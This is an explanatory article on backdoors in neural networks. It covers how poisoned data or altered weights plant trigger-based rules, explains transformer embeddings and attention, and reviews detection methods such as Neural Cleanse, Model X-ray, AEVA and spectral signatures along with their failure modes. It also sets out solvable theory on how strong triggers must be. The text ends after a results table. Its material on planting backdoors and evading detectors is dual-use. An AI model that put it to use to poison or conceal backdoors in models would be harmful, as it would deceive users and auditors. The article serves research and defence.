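# Backdoors in neural networks with learned embeddings and attention

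## What a backdoor is, and how embeddings, attention and decision boundaries work

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, word or phrase, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. A neural network computes its answers using a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them until the answers fit a collection of examples. An engineer cannot find the rule by reading the finished weights. Testing on ordinary inputs will not reveal it either, because the model performs about as well on them as it should.

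The risk arises because people obtain models in ways that give outsiders some influence over the weights. Training a large network is expensive, so many companies and researchers pay someone else to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Others train their own model on data that strangers wrote.

### BadNets and the stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoor attack of this kind, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US standards agency NIST (2025). The paper describes a scenario in which a customer chooses a network's architecture (the number and kind of its layers, or stages of computation) and has an outside firm train it. The firm returns the weights, and the customer accepts the model if it is accurate enough on images held back for testing. Because the customer fixed the architecture, a dishonest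 firm cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, so the same weights have to classify ordinary images and detect the trigger.

The main test used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Some training images showed a stop sign with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it, labelled "speed limit". The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Networks trained with a picture of a bomb or a flower as the trigger misclassified 94.2% and 93.7% of marked stop signs. The researchers also tested a single photograph of a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

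These figures illustrate the two standard measures. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here 89.3%. A customer who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. In this case, the average hides a drop in accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, from 88.3% in the honestly trained network to 82.9% in the yellow-square network and 76.3% in the bomb network. A customer who checked each class might have wondered about the lower figures, but would have needed an honestly trained network for comparison.

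Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside their convolutional networks, which are image models that slide small learned filters across the pixels. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, some first-layer filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

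Those neurons still had an effect after the network was adapted to a new task. The researchers kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored US network and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than one built the same way from a clean US network (72.7%). The trigger lowered its accuracy to 61.6% without causing any particular wrong answer.

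### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples without directly changing the weights. In weight tampering, which NIST calls "model poisoning", the attacker edits or retrains a model's parameters and passes on the modified model.

An attacker who poisons data controls only a few of the examples and sometimes their labels. In malware detection, for instance, an outsider can submit a file, but antivirus software assigns the label. The developer controls the rest of the data, the training settings and any later training. An attacker who tampers with weights has the whole model and can check both measures before releasing it. The new owner may then fine-tune the model (train it further on other data), which the attacker can't control.

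The dishonest firm in *BadNets* had both kinds of access, so it could poison the data, change the training settings or set weights by hand. The researchers mostly used poisoned data, but in one variation they altered some weights directly before the retraining on Swedish signs. In one setting, accuracy on triggered signs then dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

Planting a backdoor and using it are separate acts, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes the attacker in those terms. Poisoned training alters the model's parameters, but the backdoor stays inactive until somebody supplies an input containing the trigger. A backdoor also differs from ordinary malware. In a February 2026 account of its research on language models, Microsoft distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which conventional scanners look for, from a conditional rule encoded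 in the weights during training. A scanner for malicious code would not find such a rule.

Poison fraction is the share of the training data that is poisoned. In the digit experiment, the attack worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned, and raising the fraction made the attack more reliable but increased errors on clean images. A hundred poisoned documents are 10% of a training set of one thousand but 0.01% of a training set of one million. For language models, Souly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than the fraction.

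Besides stickers, triggers can be image patterns too faint to notice or, in text, particular tokens, whole sentences or writing styles, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

### Decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the surface where a classifier's output changes from one label to another. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which Seddik and Seddik (2026) use as their baseline in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. It multiplies each input measurement by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. This total, called the score, is w·x + c, where x is the list of measurements, w is the list of weights and c is the constant. The boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero, which forms a straight line when there are two measurements and a flat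 plane when there are three.

Suppose a classifier receives only the share of red in a sign, r, and the share of yellow, y. A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". A clean classifier might use the score 4r − 1, which doesn't depend on yellow, while a backdoored one might use 4r − 5y − 1.

| Sign | r | y | Honest score | Backdoored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
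| Speed limit | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Stop with yellow sticker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

If clean signs contain no yellow, the two classifiers agree on all of them, so no test on clean signs can tell the classifiers apart. The backdoor lies in a direction along which ordinary data never vary. The digit triggers in *BadNets* similarly occupied a corner of the image that is always dark in clean examples. The sticker also lowers the backdoored score by 1.5 whatever else is on the sign, because in a linear classifier the effect of adding a pattern does not depend on the rest of the input.

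In this example, the backdoor is detectable because it puts the decision boundary closer to the clean stop sign. An input's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the clean stop sign, this is 1.4/4 = 0.35 in the classifier without the backdoor and 1.4/√41, about 0.22, in the backdoored one, so a smaller change can switch the label. Trigger inversion tries to recover an unknown trigger from small changes like this by searching for the smallest one that sends all inputs to one output.

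A deep network usually ends in a linear classifier too, but the classifier acts on an internal vector that the earlier layers compute. Its decision boundary is flat in the space of those vectors but can be curved and folded in pixel space. How far the analogy with the simple case holds depends on how training changes the earlier layers. In the linear regime, also called lazy learning, the internal features stay fixed and training fits only a linear read-out on top of them. In feature learning, these features also adapt to the data, including any poisoned data.

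### From a sentence to a prediction

The transformer is the type of network behind current language models and many image models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for inspecting language models, uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" as an example. Software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of text that the model works with. A token may be a word or a piece of one. The language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum".

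The model then looks up each token in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Embeddings can also represent image patches or whole inputs. Training adjusts the numbers in the table along with the model's other weights, so the position of "Rome" relative to "Paris" depends on the training data.

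After the embedding step, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any point as the original embedding plus the sum of all previous layers' outputs. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Information that a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

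A layer consists of a small network that processes each position separately and a set of attention heads, which compute how much each position reads from every other position. *Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), breaks the attention calculation into steps. To update position i, a head scores how well the vector there matches the vector at each available position j. It scales the scores and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Then it transforms the vector at each position j, multiplies the result by that position's weight, and adds the total to the residual stream at i.

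Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. If three tokens have scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0, they receive about 84%, 11% and 4% of the weight. Adding a fourth token with a score of 6 gives that token about 94% and reduces the first token's share to about 5%, although the first token's score has not changed.

In most text-generating models, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Some other transformers, including the text classifier BERT, let positions read in both directions. In both kinds, attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has an embedding table and an output step but no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but its prediction can't depend on any word before "Barack". A trigger at the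 start of a long prompt can therefore affect the answer at the end only if attention carries its influence there.

At the last position, an output step converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the Colosseum sentence, the most likely token is "Rome". To write more text, the model appends the new token and runs again. A transformer that sorts film reviews into positive and negative needs only two output scores. Its last step is the same kind of linear classifier as in the stop-sign example, applied to a vector the network has learned to compute.

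### Probes and activation patching

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test what they encode. Suppose a researcher runs a thousand labelled film reviews through a language model, saves the layer 10 vector at the last token of each, and fits a linear classifier to predict "positive" or "negative" from those vectors. The language model's weights stay frozen. If the probe does well on reviews it was not fitted on, the vectors at layer 10 contain information about sentiment. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) gives sentiment and parts of speech as typical targets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's popularity to studies that tested for properties such as sentence length and grammatical category.

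A probe can detect information in a model without showing whether the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about models' true-or-false judgements. In backdoor research, a probe may well detect a trigger word in the vectors of a model with no backdoor, because the word is in the input. Detecting the word is therefore little evidence that it changes the model's answer.

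Activation patching tests that directly by copying one component's activation (its internal output for a given input) from one run into another and measuring the effect on the final output. The technique is also known by other names, such as causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. The first uses a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and produces "Paris". The second uses a matching sentence about the Colosseum and produces "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum run, but replaces the vector at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the change. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers normally repeat the test across many layers and positions. To study a backdoor,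 they can patch between a run with the trigger and one without it.

### Fixed spaces and learned spaces

In the stop-sign example, the axes are red and yellow both before and after training. Pixels are similar, since a yellow square makes the same change to the same pixels whatever the weights are. It therefore makes sense to ask how large a change moves an image across the decision boundary. The distance between two tokens, however, depends on where training has placed them in the embedding table, and poisoned examples affect that placement. A trigger's influence also depends on the other tokens in the input, because attention is divided among them, so the constant shift of 1.5 has no obvious counterpart in models with learned embeddings and attention.

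Conclusions drawn from fixed spaces may therefore fail in learned ones. NIST observes that most defences were designed for convolutional image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and Seddik and Seddik warn that audits based on linear reasoning can underestimate how vulnerable a feature-learning network is. A learned space might also make a backdoor easier to find. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, reports that trigger tokens in backdoored transformers draw attention away from the rest of the input, a symptom that a classifier without attention could not show. Experiments on each kind of model are needed to determine which older results still hold in learned spaces.

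## Image classifiers: finding a backdoor from the decision boundary

In the stop-sign example, the backdoor brought the decision boundary closer to the clean sign. Early defences for image classifiers used this effect to find backdoors. If a single small change makes the classifier give every image the same label, that label may have a backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the classic version of this test, which needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every image. If a 16-pixel sticker makes the model classify every image as "speed limit", the smallest such change for that label can't be larger than 16 pixels. For a label without a backdoor, the change usually has to be much larger.

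The method represents a candidate trigger as a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds colours. The altered image is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, so a pixel with mask value 0 keeps its colour and a pixel with mask value 1 takes the pattern's colour. For one label at a time, an optimiser adjusts both to minimise

classification error towards that label + λ × (sum of the mask values).

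The second term keeps the mask small, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the candidate trigger sent more than 99% of clean images to the target label. Fractional mask values let the optimiser calculate which small changes to the mask would reduce the total.

The search produces one mask size per label, and an outlier test then compares them. The test finds the median size and then the median of the labels' distances from it. If these are 100 and 10, the 10 is multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 15. A label with a mask size of 30 then has an anomaly index of (100 − 30)/15, or about 4.7, and the test flags it because the index is above the threshold of 2. A label with a mask size of 80 has an index of 1.3 and passes. A mask size of 170 also gives 4.7, but the test ignores unusually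 large masks because they mean the label is hard to reach.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored models. They trained four with the *BadNets* method on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two collections of faces. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack that ties the trigger to particular neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all their clean counterparts. The test also flagged 23 clean labels in a face model with 1,283 labels.

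The recovered triggers all worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they did not always resemble the originals. For handwritten digits, the recovered mask was in the same place as the original and had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the original. For one of the neuron-based models, the recovered mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, and appeared in a different part of the image. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites further evidence that patterns other than the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor, so it treats finding a working trigger and finding the attacker's trigger as separate problems.

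The difference matters when removing the backdoor. In the same neuron-based model, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original's stayed at 87.3%. It worked better to fine-tune each model briefly on clean images, with the recovered trigger added to a fifth of them and the correct labels kept. This cut the original trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the original trigger's success rate above 93% in the four *BadNets* models.

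A small mask does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes Neural Cleanse finding a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the recovered pattern looked like an airplane and made the model answer "airplane". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, uses the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that models develop on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Neural Cleanse's search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a patch trigger, the kind it was designed to find.

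### Model X-ray

Neural Cleanse estimates how close the boundary is. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, map which label the model assigns to each region. They take three clean images, say of a frog, a ship and a dog, and consider the plane through them, where every point is a pixel-by-pixel combination of the three. They lay a grid of 10,000 points over the plane, extending well beyond the original images, and record the model's label at each point.

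On a map of a clean model's decision boundaries, the frog, ship and dog labels cover large regions. In a backdoored model, those regions shrink and the attacker's target label surrounds them, covering as much as 80% to 90% of the map. Su and colleagues suggest that this happens because the backdoor creates a shortcut to the target label, so even a minor change to a clean image can make the model predict that label.

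Two numbers summarize each map. The area measure is the share of the map assigned to the labels of the three clean images. The entropy measure is the Rényi entropy, log(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α), which shows how evenly all the labels divide the map. Here pᵢ is each label's share of the area and α is 10. Ten labels with equal shares give about 2.3 (using natural logarithms), while a map with one label covering 85% gives about 0.2. A low value of either measure suggests a backdoor. Averaging over 20 maps takes 60 clean images and requires only the model's final labels, not its weights or scores.

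Su and colleagues tested four combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, they trained 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models per attack, using seven attacks. Four attacks poisoned the data (BadNets, SSBA, LF and BPP) and three modified the model or its training (TrojanNN, LIRA and Blind). The table gives the average AUROC over the seven attacks. AUROC is the probability that a random backdoored model looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column shows the attack on which the area measure did worst.

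| Dataset (labels) | Network | Neural Cleanse | Entropy measure | Area measure | Area measure, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | PreActResNet-18 | 0.768 | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.747 |
| GTSRB traffic signs (43) | MobileNet-V3-Large | 0.890 | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | PreActResNet-34 | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.980 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet-10 (10) | ViT-B-16 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.944 | 0.861 |

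The first three networks are convolutional, but ViT-B-16 is a transformer with learned embeddings and attention, so those components alone do not prevent a boundary test from finding a backdoor. ViT-B-16 is still an easier case than a language model because its inputs are pixels and its output is one of ten labels.

AUROC compares models with one another, so it doesn't provide the cut-off needed to judge a single suspect model. Using a separate cut-off for each dataset, Su and colleagues correctly classified 87.5% of models on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-100. The models included ready-made backdoored ones from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences. The cut-off for the area measure ranged from 0.040 on CIFAR-100 to 0.184 on CIFAR-10, so a defender would probably need reference models trained on similar data to choose a cut-off.

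The main tests used a poison fraction of 10%. Detection was worse at 1%, although some of the attacks were also weaker. When each of ten classes had its own target label, the area measure's AUROC was 0.746 and the entropy measure's was 0.423, which is worse than guessing. An attack called Blended, which mixes a pattern into the whole image, evaded the entropy measure. WaNet, which warps the image, made the clean regions larger than in a clean model, so a defender looking for shrunken regions would miss it.

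### AEVA and the linear case

Neural Cleanse and Model X-ray rely on patterns that researchers observed in trained networks. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) tries to derive such a pattern mathematically. It studies adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that push it towards another label. It proves that, for a linear model with enough poisoned examples, these perturbations concentrate on the trigger's input dimensions (for an image, the pixels that the trigger covers).

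A model with two inputs shows why. The input x is 1 or −1, and the trigger input t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In N clean examples, t is 0 and the correct answer equals x. In P poisoned examples, t is 1 and the answer is always 1, with both values of x equally common. Fitting a linear score by least squares gives x a weight of N/(N + P) and t a weight of 1, because t always occurs with the answer 1 in the poisoned examples, while the two values of x cancel out.

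An adversarial search that follows the gradient changes each input in proportion to its weight. With 1,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, the trigger input has a weight of 1 and the other input 0.91, so about 52% of the perturbation falls on the trigger input. With 9,000 poisoned examples, the other input's weight drops to 0.1 and the trigger's share rises to 91%. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger's dimensions tends to zero as the number of poisoned examples grows without limit.

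That limit is far from a typical attack. At the limit, the weights on ordinary inputs also tend to zero, so the model's scores on clean inputs shrink toward zero. In AEVA's experiments, only about 10% of the training data was poisoned.

To extend the result towards deep networks, Guo and colleagues relied on earlier theory in which an infinitely wide network behaves like kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. They assumed a particular fixed similarity function, classes of equal size, examples drawn independently from a uniform distribution and, again, unlimited poison. Because the similarity function never changes, the proof applies to the linear regime and leaves out feature learning. Its conclusion is also weaker, because the perturbation outside the trigger's pixels is zero only on average, and large individual perturbations could still cancel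 out. They acknowledge that the proof does not directly address a deep network.

The AEVA paper tested the idea on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger. Perturbations towards the backdoored label often had a sharp peak, but about 47% of those peaks were no higher than peaks for clean labels. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak from several images. If the images are independent, the chance that none of six shows an unusual peak is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA then applies an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse.

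Like Model X-ray, AEVA needs only the model's final labels. On three image datasets, it identified 91.7% to 96.7% of backdoored models and 95.4% to 99.2% of clean ones. It could not identify the backdoored label when the trigger was large, and on CIFAR-10 it worked well only when fewer than three of the ten labels were backdoored.

### Spectral signatures

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for them in the learned representation (the internal vectors of a late layer) rather than at the decision boundary. Their method depends on feature learning, which AEVA's proof excludes. The trigger strongly predicts the label in the poisoned data, so training tends to amplify the trigger's signal in the representation, which separates poisoned examples from clean ones with the same label.

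The defender trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender collects the network's internal vectors, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. Suppose 90 clean examples sit at 0 on this line and 10 poisoned ones sit at 10. The average is 1, so the clean examples score 1 and the poisoned ones score 81. The defender assumes a maximum number of poisoned examples, deletes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest.

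Tran and colleagues also proved that the method separates the clean and poisoned examples of a label if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the label's examples, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The condition requires the averages to be at least about 7.7σ apart at a poisoned share of 10%, and about 24.5σ apart at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and its constants are loose.

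The CIFAR-10 tests added 500 mislabelled images with a trigger to the 5,000 clean training images of one class. One round of deletion left at most seven of the 500. After retraining, the attack success rate was within about one percentage point of the error rate in a network that was never poisoned. With 250 poisoned images, the worst result left 57 in place, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label on only 2% of triggered images. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, because clean photographs already vary so much.

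Spectral signatures fail when the representation does not separate poisoned images from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images lay close to clean images of the target class, and the method found none of them for most pairs of classes, even when the poisoned class was known in advance. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports that the method worked well on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB when several attacks poisoned the same dataset. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it as part of a defence for models that many parties train together.

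### Assumptions behind boundary-based detection

Neural Cleanse, Model X-ray and AEVA work best under these conditions:

- The trigger is small, fixed and effective on almost any image.
- The model has a manageable number of labels, and most of them have no backdoor.
- The input is continuous, so that a slightly altered input is still a valid input.

Neural Cleanse and AEVA depend most on the trigger being small and fixed. Model X-ray also detected some triggers that vary from image to image. In Wang and colleagues' tests on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, because the backdoored label's mask was then as large as the other labels' masks. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that trigger inversion missed WaNet because the recovered triggers were small for both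 clean and backdoored pairs of classes. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, found that existing inversion methods failed to detect models whose trigger was a change of artistic style, which is not a fixed pattern of pixels.

InverTune, a newer defence, has a similar weakness. It searches for local patches in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In an experiment reported in *GARD* (2026), it correctly identified "banana" as the target of a patch trigger. When the researchers replaced the patch with a trigger spread over the whole image, InverTune identified "screen" instead, although the backdoor still worked on 93.77% of triggered images.

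The number of labels affects running time and accuracy. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each label, which took 5.2 hours for the face model with 1,283 labels, though a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse took six hours on versions of CLIP adapted to particular tasks and did worse than a newer method. Object detectors label several things in one picture, which multiplies the possible combinations. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed about 50 hours on average for one detector, while the TrojAI contest allowed ten minutes. A specialised scanner, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds by considering only polygon-shaped patches and dropping unpromising candidates early.

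The outlier test also needs a majority of clean labels for comparison. On traffic signs, it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors, even though the search still recovered the triggers. With two labels, as in a classifier of positive and negative reviews, the test can't work because both mask sizes are equally far from their median. The anomaly index is then always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the masks is.

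Text does not satisfy the assumption that input is continuous. A pixel can become slightly yellower, but no token is a small step from "film" towards "ship", and there is no plane of intermediate sentences for Model X-ray to map. Trigger inversion therefore needs a different kind of search for text. In the TrojAI programme, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach overall, but methods that worked on images often failed on language until teams substantially reworked them. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be subtle. In one TrojAI round, however, a team separated every backdoored language model from the clean ones by searching for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger.

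## Linear models and models that learn features: what solvable theory shows

AEVA's proof covers a model whose features never change and a training set with unlimited poison. Most attackers can poison only a small part of the training data, and most networks learn their features. Seddik and Seddik study this case with a model small enough to solve exactly. They calculate how strong a trigger must be at each poison fraction, and how that strength changes once the model has a feature that can respond to the poison.

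### Three clusters and a quadratic neuron

The clean data form two clusters of equal size, one for each class. Each input is a list of numbers equal to its class average plus random noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). The average is μ for the source class, which has the label +1, and −μ for the target class, which has the label −1. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source examples, adds the trigger αv to each and changes their labels to −1. Here v is the trigger's direction and α is its strength. The training data then contain three clusters:

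| Cluster | Share of training data | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean target | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

Because π is a fraction of the source examples only, the poisoned fraction of the whole training set is π/2. If π is 1%, one training example in 200 carries the trigger.

We assume for now that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The signal strength S is then the length of μ, and the best possible classifier has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When S is 1.5, this accuracy is 93.3%. The main results are for a hidden trigger, meaning one at a right angle to μ. A trigger that points from the source class towards the target class would also fool a clean model, so it would not need a backdoor.

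The classifier is a single neuron with the score

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which is the linear classifier from the stop-sign example with a middle term added. The middle term measures how far the input lies along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by β/2. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between score and label, assuming an unlimited supply of examples from the three clusters.

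β is zero in the linear regime and free in the feature-learning regime, where u points along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik assume this direction instead of deriving it from training. To check the assumption, they trained u along with the other weights in one setting (S = 1.5, π = 10%). The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at a trigger strength of 4, and 64% at a strength of 16. A feature frozen in a random direction typically has 1/√d of the maximum overlap for a d-dimensional input, or about 3% for 1,000 dimensions.

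### Two scaling laws

In the linear regime, poisoned examples make the model put some weight on the trigger direction. When poison is rare, this weight is proportional to πα, where π is the amount of poison and α is the trigger strength. The trigger moves a test input a distance α along the same direction, so it changes the input's score by an amount proportional to πα². To keep the same effect as π changes, an attacker needs a trigger strength proportional to π^(−1/2). With a hundredth of the poison, for example, the trigger must be ten times as strong.

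The quadratic term responds more sharply to trigger strength. For clean inputs, u·x is usually between −2 and 2, but for triggered inputs it is near α, so its square is near α². The poisoned examples all have the label −1, so training gives β a negative value proportional to πα². On a triggered test input, β multiplies another α², so the score changes in proportion to πα⁴. The trigger strength needed for a given change in score is therefore proportional to π^(−1/4). With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong.

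β is zero without poison, so the poison creates a trigger detector that the clean model lacks. Seddik and Seddik cite Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), who argue that a backdoor is a strong spurious feature.

The squared term also bends the decision boundary from a flat surface into a parabola. Squaring removes the sign, so when poison is rare, the opposite trigger, −αv, works almost as well as the planted one. In a linear model, the opposite trigger would move the score in the opposite direction.

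The effect cannot grow forever, because the poisoned examples change the weights less once the model fits them well. In the limit of rare poison and strong triggers, the attack success rate is

Φ(−S + F·(1 + 2S²)/S),

where F rises from 0 with no backdoor to 1 with the strongest possible one. In the linear regime, F is πα²/(πα² + 2). With feature learning, it is πα⁴/(πα⁴ + 4). To reach a target success rate a, the attacker needs F to equal

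κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a))/(1 + 2S²).

Solving for α gives these trigger strengths:

- linear regime: [2κ/((1 − κ)π)]^(1/2)
- feature learning: [4κ/((1 − κ)π)]^(1/4)

The ratio of the first to the second is [κ/((1 − κ)π)]^(1/4), the factor by which an auditor who assumes a linear model would overestimate the trigger size the attacker needs. For S = 1.5 and a target of 90%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, κ is about 0.76 and κ/(1 − κ) is about 3.14. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the noise.

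| π | Linear regime | Feature learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 251 | 19 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,507 | 60 | 42 |

The first row is only approximate because the formulas are meant for cases where poison is rare. With the paper's exact weights, the feature-learning model needs a strength of about 7.7 at 1% poison instead of 6.0, so the ratio falls to about 3.3. At one in a million, the correction is negligible.

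The quadratic feature only needs to align partly with the trigger. Seddik and Seddik estimate that the less demanding law applies once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum. This threshold is about 32% when π is 1% and about 3% when π is one in a million, so the attack needs less feature learning when the poison is rarer.

Both laws also imply that a fixed number of poisoned examples needs a stronger trigger as the amount of clean data grows. Experiments on language models can test this prediction.

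### Clean accuracy and the ceiling on success

In both regimes, when poison is rare, average clean accuracy differs from Φ(S) only by an amount proportional to π². The poisoned labels make −1 slightly more common, which shifts scores near the boundary towards −1. As a result, some source inputs near the boundary become misclassified, while some target inputs that were misclassified become correct. The two clean clusters are equally dense at the boundary, so these changes cancel to first order in π when accuracy is averaged over both classes.

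The first-order effects on accuracy cancel on average, but not within each class. For S = 1.5 and π = 1%, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points on the source class and rises by the same amount on the target class. Seddik and Seddik's claim that the attack leaves no first-order signature for a defender to detect is therefore true only of the average. Even so, a defender would learn little from the change in each class, because it does not depend on the trigger's strength and the same number of mislabelled examples with no trigger would also cause it.

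No trigger, however strong, brings the attack success rate to 100%. As the trigger gets stronger, the average score of the triggered inputs approaches their training label, −1. Individual scores still vary around that average because the inputs have noise along μ and the model needs a weight on μ to classify clean inputs. When poison is rare, this weight is S/(1 + S²), so the attack fails on a triggered input if its noise along μ exceeds (1 + S²)/S standard deviations. The attack success rate therefore cannot exceed Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is 98.5% for S = 1.5. Feature learning doesn't change this limit, but it lets the attack reach it with a weaker trigger. (1 + S²)/S is at least 2, so the limit is always at least 97.7% and gives the defender little protection.

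### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on a synthetic dataset and three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. To measure the required trigger strength, they trained on 10,000 artificial points drawn from Gaussian clusters with the same class means and pixel covariance as each image pair, rather than on the images themselves. For values of π from 1% to 36%, they searched for the trigger strengths that gave success rates of 60% and 90%.

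The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 in the linear regime and −1/4 with feature learning. Because the points were Gaussian, the agreement supports the calculation but doesn't establish that photographs follow the same laws. The 42-fold ratio at one in a million is extrapolated from the formula, far outside the tested range.

The paper also reports success rates at fixed trigger strengths. These are the results for π = 1%:

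| Image pair | Feature learning, α = 1 | Feature learning, α = 5 | Linear, α = 1 | Linear, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 100% | 15% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 99% | 7% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 99% | 33% | 42% |

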